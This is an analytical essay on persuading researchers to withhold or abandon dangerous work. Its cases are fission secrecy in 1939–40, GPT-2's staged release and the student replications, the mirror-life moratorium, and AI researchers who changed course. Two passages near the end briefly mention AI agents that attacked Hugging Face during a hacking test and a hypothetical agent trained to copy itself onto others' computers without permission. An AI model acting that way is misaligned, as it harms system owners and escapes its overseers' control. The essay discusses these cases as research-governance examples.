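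In Britain, the physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts. He still agreed to go along, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, could refer anyone else who submitted a paper on fission neutrons to the organisers.

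Joliot and his colleagues refused anyway. Weart gives several reasons, drawn mainly from what they later remembered:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- Rivals who published might overshadow them.
- They could scarcely believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community were promoting it.
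- Without first claim to new discoveries, they might not get the money they needed to develop nuclear power.
- Copies sent around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, whose scientists already understood why chain reactions mattered.

The French also thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. At the time, physicists imagined a bomb containing tons of natural uranium, which the French correctly believed would not work. The later bombs relied on uranium-235, a rare isotope that nobody had yet seriously considered separating in sufficient quantity, and plutonium, which nobody yet knew about.

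Their first reply, on about 5 April, called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news agency had already announced the Washington group's results. In fact, those results concerned different neutrons from the ones the French had found. They appear a few seconds after fission and can't sustain a chain reaction by themselves. The agency had wrongly described the French discovery as confirming the Washington results. Szilard explained the difference and asked again. Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now".

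Pegram gave up soon afterwards, not knowing how many others had agreed. Szilard later recalled a second misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber, in Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. Both refusals therefore rested partly on false reports that secrecy had already failed. Szilard could have corrected these reports sooner if he had kept everyone informed about who had agreed and what was already public.

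On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is, and it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their academy. The French had assumed that many other laboratories were doing the same experiment, but according to Weart only Columbia was. If the French and Columbia had both withheld their results, the official programmes in Britain and Germany would probably have started later, though nobody can say by how much.

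### Why secrecy held in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States mostly carried on. Szilard helped bring about a US government committee on uranium, led by Lyman Briggs, and hoped it would deal with secrecy. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who refrained from publishing, because they had not yet established their reputations. The committee did little and rarely met. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

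Szilard delayed publishing his own work before he asked others to do the same. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper which concluded that a nuclear reactor could probably work, and asked the editor to delay printing it until further notice. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

The next dispute was over carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Anderson and Fermi had measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Szilard had again failed to persuade him, but this time Pegram, the head of the group, intervened and asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi did.

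Weart suggests that this decision might conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War. Later in 1940, German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbs many neutrons. They switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Had the American figure been published, they might have checked their own. The argument is plausible, but even with the right figure, Germany would have needed very pure graphite, a great deal of uranium, and a government willing to pay for a huge programme with an uncertain result. Secrecy may have kept German physicists from an easier route to a reactor, but this does not show that it prevented a German bomb.

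In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper, saying that his own paper was secret and implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, although the government had refused to organise one. The delay was probably wise, but Szilard should have told Turner that the request was private.

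On 15 June the *Physical Review* published an experiment by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson that demonstrated the first step of Turner's process. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work on new elements with the fission problem, so an appeal to conscience could not have worked on them unless someone had first explained why their result was dangerous.

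Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, solved this problem by asking journal editors to send his committee papers on fission before publication. He wrote to them on his own initiative, after arguing for censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and becoming chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. The committee circulated the papers by mail for comment, passed the harmless ones and restricted the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled American publication on fission, without government participation.

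Breit had several advantages over Szilard. He held a position in a respected institution, the editors could apply the rule to everyone, and the French could no longer undermine it by publishing first. The war had also changed people's minds. As the German army pursued the defeated French, Ernest Lawrence, who directed a leading laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier but now felt that the United States was essentially at war.

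The change in opinion doesn't seem to have come from a better argument that a bomb was possible. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, writes that for about two years after the first dispute, Fermi did not believe anyone could build one. In the spring of 1941 he still told a visitor that he only wanted to find out whether a reactor would work. Yet by then he had kept the carbon figure private for about a year. His example supports Tomas's approach, which is to look for an action Aisha can accept without changing her estimate of the danger.

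### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and could write a page or more of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses. OpenAI decided to withhold the full model before anyone outside had it, along with its training data and training code. It released a technical paper and a much smaller model with 117 million parameters.

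OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment and was unsure whether it was the right decision. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the work, but withholding the model would limit how many could release a similar one at first and give people time to discuss what to do. OpenAI also wanted AI researchers to develop rules for publishing dangerous work before they badly needed them, as researchers in biotechnology and computer security had tried to do. This goal did not depend on GPT-2 itself being very dangerous.

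Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Critics said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking media attention. One contributor to the online magazine The Gradient argued that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and would slow further progress. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that access to AI is not good in itself, and that people should ask what others will use it for.

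Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, decided to build a copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he reported spending about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. He trained the model in about a week, using computers lent by a Google programme for researchers. He announced that he would release it on 1 July 2019 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He also published a long essay arguing for release, partly on the grounds that the technology would make people deal with online misinformation, and invited readers to prove him wrong.

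Six days after the essay, Leahy announced that he would not release the model. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong forum discussion with the same title as his announcement, quotes his explanation. Before the announcement, he had talked for about an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI. They were friendly, showed him that the company had debated the decision more than he had realised, and told him about possible dangers. He came away less confident in some of his arguments, but still "wasn't really convinced to not release".

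A conversation with Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, changed Leahy's decision. Leahy came to think the important question was how researchers would behave when someone eventually made something truly dangerous. They would need accepted safety norms by then. Competition pushes researchers and companies to publish first, so a cautious group has to know that others won't ridicule it or exploit its delay. He concluded that researchers should respect each other's safety concerns even when those concerns turn out to be wrong. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2.

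His model also turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next word, was 43.79 on WikiText2, a standard test made from Wikipedia articles, while OpenAI's was 18.67 (lower is better). On another test, LAMBADA, the scores were 109.47 and 8.63. Leahy thought his copy was no more dangerous than the small model OpenAI had already released, though someone might save computing power by using it as a starting point for a better one. He said that its power did not affect his main arguments, which is consistent, since he was arguing for a norm for later models. But it also means that he gave up less, and prevented less harm, than it first appeared.

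Some readers of *The Hacker Learns to Trust* suspected that status had mattered more than argument, because an unknown student had suddenly received respectful attention from well-known researchers, and withholding a failed model on principle was less embarrassing than releasing it. One reader thought he would have published out of spite if the same arguments had come with insults. Another replied that an hour with the most prestigious people involved had not changed Leahy's decision, and that Leahy had also engaged with rude comments online. In a later comment, Leahy called the decision mostly symbolic. He said that learning of his failure had made him want to release the model, because most of the safety concerns no longer applied.

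Readers also disagreed about whether Leahy should have approached OpenAI privately first. That would have been more courteous, and he could still have gone public a week later. But Shlegeris, whose argument changed Leahy's mind, confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy without the public announcement. Leahy's deadline gave people who disagreed with him a reason to contact him, and his promise to reconsider gave them some hope of persuading him.

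Two master's students at Brown University reached the opposite conclusion in August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the pair had no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted the code for Grover, the fake-news model, and used computing time worth about $50,000 from the same Google programme that had helped Leahy. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they reported, and they released it.

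They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and they had shown that it wasn't. Since many others could also copy it, withholding their version would protect nobody, while releasing it would help researchers build detectors for machine-written text. This is a strong answer to a request to withhold work on the grounds that others would take a long time to rediscover it. However, many spammers who lacked $50,000 or a team that could adapt research code could still download the finished model for free.

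They had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers with technical questions, without success, whereas OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost immediately. A conversation might not have changed their decision as it had changed Leahy's, because their argument was different from his and their model worked.

### What happened after the releases

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. In May it published a model with about 350 million parameters and shared the larger ones with selected partners. It published a model half the size of the full one in August and the full model in November. OpenAI could change its plan as new evidence arrived. For the May release, it considered how easily people could use each size, whether anyone was already misusing the smaller ones, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar.

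OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) cites "minimal evidence of misuse" as one reason for publishing the two largest models, along with the good uses people had found for the smaller ones. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no evidence that anyone had done so. The company acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

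This finding may mean that GPT-2 was never dangerous, or that the staged release kept the dangerous version away from people who would have misused it. The Brown students' model provides a rough test, because anyone could download it for more than two months before OpenAI's final release. If criminals had strongly wanted such a tool, some sign of that would probably have appeared. But two months is a short time, and machine-written spam is hard to recognise.

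The strategy delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months, until the Brown release. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, some of which had also chosen a staged release. According to Lawfare, the team behind Grover withheld its largest model partly because of OpenAI's argument, and AI21 Labs limited its release to a model size that others had already made public. OpenAI thus had some success establishing a norm, though it could not stop replication.

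The norm did not last for every kind of model. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Leahy also co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to build and release a model like GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, because the only real secret was that such a model was possible. It adds that well-funded groups could now build their own, while safety researchers without much money needed one to study. EleutherAI said it would still not release a truly unprecedented model whose abilities nobody could know.

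Leahy's two positions are compatible. In 2019 he withheld a weak model to support a norm, and later he supported releasing models whose dangers he thought people understood. He has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the most important thing is to stop the development of superintelligent AI, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A persuader who concluded in 2019 that he favored secrecy in general would have misread his reasons.

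Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI staff who had spoken to Leahy, looked back on GPT-2 in 2024, when he was working at Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him as saying that well-founded predictions of harm will eventually come true, but that people have "a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. In *GPT2 five years on*, Clark also recommends advocating a few ideas that would be good in any future instead of betting on one very confident forecast.

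He was writing mainly about government policy, and he thought laws especially risky because governments rarely return powers once they have them. Researchers can end a delay much more easily, but his point about timing still applies to anyone who asks for one. If the predicted harm doesn't appear within the six months, a researcher who agreed to wait has given something up without visible benefit, and colleagues may take the next warning less seriously. OpenAI reduced this problem by admitting its uncertainty and promising to discuss the strategy publicly after six months.

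### Comparing the requests

| Decision | Who made the case | What they offered | What the researchers expected of others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joliot's group, April 1939 | Two refugee physicists | Certified priority and shared manuscripts | Rivals would publish, or copies would leak | Published |
| American physicists, summer 1940 | Breit's committee, through the journals | Later publication with the original date | Other authors would face the same review | Withheld |
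| Leahy, June 2019 | OpenAI staff and Shlegeris | A respectful discussion and a part in setting a norm | Researchers would respect each other's caution in future | Withheld |
| Brown students, August 2019 | OpenAI, through its public statements | No individual offer that they mention | Others would replicate the model anyway | Released |

The objection that someone else will do the same work was much weaker in 1939 than in 2019. In 1939 only two groups were doing the key experiment, so an agreement between Paris and Columbia could have gained useful time. Joliot overestimated the competition, partly because of Fermi's letter. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper described the design and showed that it worked, and several groups copied the model within six months.

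Neither Szilard nor OpenAI could show that publication would certainly lead to harm. Szilard warned of a possible weapon that most of his colleagues thought unlikely, and OpenAI could describe several plausible kinds of misuse but no actual victims. Szilard's case was stronger because the possible harm was so large that even Fermi's 10% chance of a chain reaction might have justified a few months' delay. OpenAI's case depended more on how many people would misuse GPT-2, which nobody knew. Shlegeris could avoid that question with Leahy because he was arguing about a precedent. But an argument from precedent applies to almost any result, so it needs a limit, such as a short delay or a review by people outside the lab. Otherwise researchers would have to withhold harmless work indefinitely as practice for withholding dangerous work.

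The telegram to Joliot dealt with the risk of losing priority, the easiest obstacle to remove, but not with money. If the French had published nothing, they would have had little to show potential funders of nuclear power research. Szilard later recognised a similar problem when he proposed paying young physicists who withheld their results. Leahy, by contrast, had no grant or thesis at stake, and his model had failed, so his case is weak evidence that a good conversation can persuade someone to withhold a valuable result.

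The French also needed a reason to believe that others would comply. The most useful additions to the telegram would probably have been Fermi's signature and the names of those who had already agreed. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Joliot could in any case end the secrecy for everyone by publishing alone, an example of the unilateralist's curse. Breit reduced that danger by working through the journals, which made it harder for one physicist to publish what the committee had restricted.

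AI researchers can post a preprint without a journal's approval, so anyone trying Breit's approach today would have to find another point that many projects pass through. In 2019 one such point was Google's programme for lending computers, which both Leahy and the Brown students used. Leahy praised it for giving him access without rigorous formal qualifications or applications. Someone who wanted to delay copies of GPT-2 could have asked Google to wait before lending computers for that purpose, but checking every application would also have slowed the many students whose projects posed no danger.

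## Researchers who gave up or changed a line of work

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had hoped to help build a mirror cell, a living cell whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. She gave up the work for safety reasons when it was little more than a research agenda, whereas the physicists of 1939 and the students who copied GPT-2 had finished results to publish or withhold. Her change of mind is the best-documented recent case of its kind, because she and several of the people who influenced her have described how it happened.

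### How biologists turned against mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Chemists call this property chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror cell, which nobody has made, would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to choose ambitious ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Everybody there thought mirror bacteria were an exciting prospect, Ornes reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review. Such bacteria might help explain the origin of life, or make drugs that the body can't easily break down. The foundation gave $4 million to Adamala and three other researchers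 that year. UC San Diego's *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* lists assessing the risks of mirror life among the project's aims. But John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended the 2019 meeting, recalls that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was there.

In 1992, when a team reported the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University warned that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Synthetic biologists didn't seriously consider the threat because a whole mirror microbe seemed far off.

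The closer investigation began outside the field. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, started supporting Kevin Esvelt's research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on biological risks, including mirror life. Over dinner in February 2022, Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he then asked.

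Adamala joined a group trying to show that mirror life would not wipe out humanity. Colleagues in biosafety, immunology and ecology asked her questions that she thought she could answer but couldn't. She had assumed that the immune system would detect any invader, and hadn't known how much it depends on chirality. She changed her mind over several months. She told Ornes she was embarrassed that someone else had raised the risks first.

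Even a specialist could miss the danger of mirror bacteria. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. Then he considered what has to happen before the body makes antibodies. Macrophages, which find and deal with invaders, use chiral receptors to recognise them, so they might never detect a mirror bacterium. Chemists and synthetic biologists also knew little about each other's progress.

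Esvelt and Relman asked experts to refute a claim, choosing people who knew the parts of the problem they didn't. Someone who wants Maria to delay her training method could do the same by introducing her to someone who installs security fixes in hospitals. That person would know how long the fixes take, and might show that the worry is exaggerated.

### What the scientists asked for

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They write that most of them were initially sceptical. Their change of mind doesn't show how persuasive the evidence was, because anyone who stayed sceptical had little reason to sign.

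They describe how mirror bacteria could cause harm. The bacteria could live on achiral nutrients, which have no left or right form and are common in nature. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could enter an animal through small breaks in the skin or gut, as ordinary bacteria regularly do, and multiply because the immune system failed to respond. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every wild animal and plant.

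A laboratory could make its mirror bacteria depend on a substance that doesn't occur in nature. The group considers this inadequate, because the bacteria might evolve a way around the safeguard, and someone else could remove it fairly easily. Physical containment also sometimes fails. Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, note that laboratories have hundreds of possible releases of microorganisms a year, which lead to at least one or two detected infections. Most releases of artificial organisms have no consequences because the organisms are too fragile to survive outside the laboratory, but mirror bacteria might survive there if nothing could eat them.

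The 38 scientists recommend that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. But they propose no new restrictions on making smaller mirror molecules for drugs, and they want most research on synthetic cells of natural chirality to continue.

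The case against creating mirror bacteria is a nearly complete argument about a specific decision. It includes an end product, a mechanism of harm, and safer related work that researchers can still do. Creating the bacteria would add little benefit, since chemists can make mirror molecules without them. Adamala also couldn't plausibly object that someone else would do it anyway, because very few laboratories were interested in mirror life, and the group thought it was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

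She also gave up relatively little by stopping. The pandemic had slowed the project, so she had made limited progress by the time she decided not to renew the grant because of the danger. She also kept another programme, which builds synthetic cells of natural chirality and has gone well. The University of Minnesota's *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* describes her team's SpudCell, which still needs a single, more stable genome in place of seven separate loops of DNA.

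However, the safer programme overlaps with the dangerous one. As Adamala and colleagues explain, once someone can build a natural bacterium from synthetic parts, the same method would work with mirror parts. Glass, who specialises in synthetic cells, felt ill when he realised that much of his work over the past 20 years might have helped make a catastrophe possible. Adamala has given up on making a mirror organism but still develops one of the two technologies it would require, and she wants the field to build its shared tools in the open. This may well be the right balance, because ordinary synthetic cells are valuable and scientists can still restrict large mirror molecules, but a stricter critic could reasonably ask her to give up more of her work.

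### The dispute over where to stop

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond current science. He argues that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature and could mean losing medical benefits. In a *Nature* commentary, Zhu (2025) describes Ratmir Derda and colleagues' response to the *Science* article, and D. Perrin's, as part of a wider disagreement about timing, risks and restrictions. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin also doubts that mirror organisms will be made soon or would be a threat if they were. He puts them at "about position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity, but he wants research on the question to continue.

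Other critics question whether mirror bacteria would evade the immune system. Sugars called glycans exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even in bacteria that cause disease, and the immune system can recognise both. If it recognises enough of a mirror bacterium's surface, the infection might not spread unchecked. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but that the evidence for immune evasion is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, wants laboratories to test for immune evasion, which they could do with individual mirror molecules, without building a cell.

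Esvelt thinks that nobody has seriously challenged the claim that mirror life could destroy everything, and that the main uncertainty is which mirror bacterium would be worst. He sounds too confident, given how few of the relevant experiments anyone has done. But the benefits of building a mirror bacterium are so small that even a low probability of global disaster is a good enough reason to wait.

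The argument is weaker for work that has other uses. Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah and one of the 38 scientists, develops drugs from mirror molecules and disagrees with many of his colleagues about such work. He considers blanket bans too blunt and fears that people will come to regard anything called "mirror" as dangerous. He also thinks an escaped mirror organism would most likely starve, though he supports taking time to assess the risk.

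Most of the dispute concerns the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version might produce longer and purer mirror proteins than chemists can make today. Adamala and Glass would stop before anyone builds one, because Adamala believes it would then be fairly straightforward to make a living mirror cell. Zhu thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing and sees a wide gap between them and a living organism. Kay would like to explore them for drug production but hasn't decided whether they would make mirror life too easy for others to create. Fady would rather nobody made them but could accept their use outside cells if no one ever put them into an organism.

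In early 2026, the scientists behind the warning did not believe anyone was still trying to create mirror bacteria. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, had refused to fund such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The main British public funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed a moratorium even on work that leads directly to mirror life. Researchers had largely agreed not to build mirror bacteria but still disagreed about the mirror ribosome. The next international meeting was due in Singapore in autumn 2026.

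### Redmon, Bengio and Hinton

Joseph Redmon left a field in which his work was already widely used. He created YOLO, free software that finds and labels objects in images. Although he released the software, in his paper on its third version he asked what people would do with such detectors and remarked sarcastically that Google, Facebook and the military paid for much of the research, as Clark (2018) noted in his newsletter, *Import AI*.

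In February 2020 Joseph Redmon, the creator of YOLO, announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) traces the announcement to an online discussion of NeurIPS's new requirement that authors describe the broader impact of their work. Redmon wrote that he had loved the work, but that military uses and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore". He had mentioned similar worries two years earlier. He said he had seen the impact his work was having, so actual uses of the software probably influenced him more than a new argument did.

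Other developers continued without Redmon and had released a new version of YOLO by June 2020, according to Clark (2020) in *Import AI 201*. Because Redmon's code was public, his departure could not stop anyone from using or improving it. He ended his own part in the work, which satisfies the argument from complicity, but anyone who wanted to limit military use would have needed to approach him before he released the software. The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* describes sympathy from some colleagues and criticism from others, who thought he was the kind of person who should stay.

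Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential researchers in deep learning, changed his research topic but stayed in AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes how he long resisted the concerns he now holds. For most of a career that began in 1986, he saw his work as a search for the principles of intelligence and gave little thought to misuse. Around 2019 he read a draft of a book by Stuart Russell about losing control of very capable AI. He understood the argument but didn't absorb what it meant for his own career. He believed that AI as capable as humans was decades to centuries away and that society would benefit greatly long before then. It never occurred to him that perhaps some code should not be available to everyone.

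When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He had expected systems like it to lack deliberate reasoning, but ChatGPT usually at least appeared to reason that way, and GPT-4 was better. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply what was missing. He therefore shortened his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He began reading about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to guarantee control of an AI agent.

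In early 2023 Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter that called for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He then turned his own research towards safety, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit to develop AI systems that are safe by design. His decision did not change the direction of the industry, and companies went on to train much more capable models.

Bengio believes the obstacle was partly emotional, because researchers want to see their work as good for society and turn to reassuring arguments when someone suggests that it may be destructive. He told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. His memory of his own motives may be imperfect, and he warns that he is probably still biased. But his account helps explain why an argument he had understood in 2019 didn't affect his work until 2023. By then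 he had evidence about timing, some of it from his own laboratory. A persuader could ask a researcher which ability they expect AI to acquire last, and agree with them in advance on what they would do if it arrived early.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023. He had thought that AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. One of his reasons, as Bengio summarises it, is that digital computers calculate exactly, and copies of a model can share what they learn far faster than people can through speech, which conveys about 39 bits a second. A system that learned by the same principles as a human would therefore soon surpass humans.

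Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his remarks affected the company. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the usual excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Google continued to develop AI after he left. He was 75 and also gave his age as a reason for leaving, so his departure is weak evidence that a researcher in mid-career would abandon a project.

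In a more recent example, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn the public. His warning was about the leading companies as a group, and his resignation could at most slow one of them.

### Why AI is harder to give up

Much more money depends on AI than on mirror bacteria. No company was selling a product that required mirror bacteria, and the few groups interested in them relied largely on public grants, so a handful of funders could stop most of the work by refusing to fund it. AI companies can fund research from sales and investment, so government grant agencies have little power over them. Kay's position suggests that even scientists who agree about the worst outcome begin to disagree about a restriction once it threatens something useful, such as a promising class of drugs.

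Relman finds it encouraging that mirror life doesn't exist yet, because an established technology would be harder to stop. AI systems are already in use, and a researcher who leaves the field doesn't remove the models or methods that others have. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that society is now trying to catch up with AI, and that scientists should decide in advance which signs would require action on mirror biology.

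AI researchers also have no equivalent of the mirror cell, a specific thing that nearly all of them agree nobody should build. They disagree about which abilities would make a system too dangerous, and many of those abilities are useful. Biologists can get the benefits of mirror molecules without making a mirror organism, but an AI agent needs much of the same skill to repair software as to attack it. Testing AI is also riskier. Biologists can expose immune cells to mirror proteins without creating anything that reproduces, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test of their hacking ability.

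Someone making a case in AI could still look for a target that resembles the mirror cell. Suppose a colleague of Aisha's proposes to train an agent to copy itself onto other organisations' computers without permission. The case against this project is stronger than the case for stopping all work on agents, because the end product is specific, its commercial value is small, and the team could study defences inside a closed simulation instead. But the colleague might agree to drop the project and still improve the planning and hacking skills that such an agent would need. The two of them would therefore also have to settle where the preparatory work should stop, which is the same problem as in the dispute over the mirror ribosome.

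### The people who carried on

These cases can't show how often researchers change course when someone asks them to. Journalists write about a famous scientist who resigns, but a researcher who hears the same argument and keeps working usually has nothing to announce. Suppose ten researchers are known to have given up a topic, but we don't know how many heard the argument for doing so. If 20 people heard it, half were persuaded, but if 2,000 heard it, only 0.5% were.

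Zhu, Kay and Ellington are exceptions because mirror life became a public controversy, so journalists asked people on both sides for their views. Most conversations about AI research leave no such record. Some changes go unrecorded too, as when a student drops an idea after talking to a supervisor. The public record therefore omits some researchers who changed course, but it probably omits far more who heard a case and carried on. Gates's interviews avoid part of this problem because the researchers were chosen before anyone knew how they would react.

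The well-known cases also involve people in unusual positions. Hinton could retire, and Bengio was famous enough to attract money for a new organisation. Adamala had another programme in the same laboratory. A doctoral student whose visa depends on their only project can't expect an experience much like hers. Redmon was a graduate student, but he had already written widely used software.

Anyone who regularly tries to persuade researchers to change course can collect better evidence by writing down each person's name, the exact request and the date before the first conversation. A year later, they can record what everyone on the list did, including the people who never replied. They should count well-founded decisions to continue separately from refusals to discuss the request, since a researcher like Kay may have considered every argument and still have good reasons to go on.
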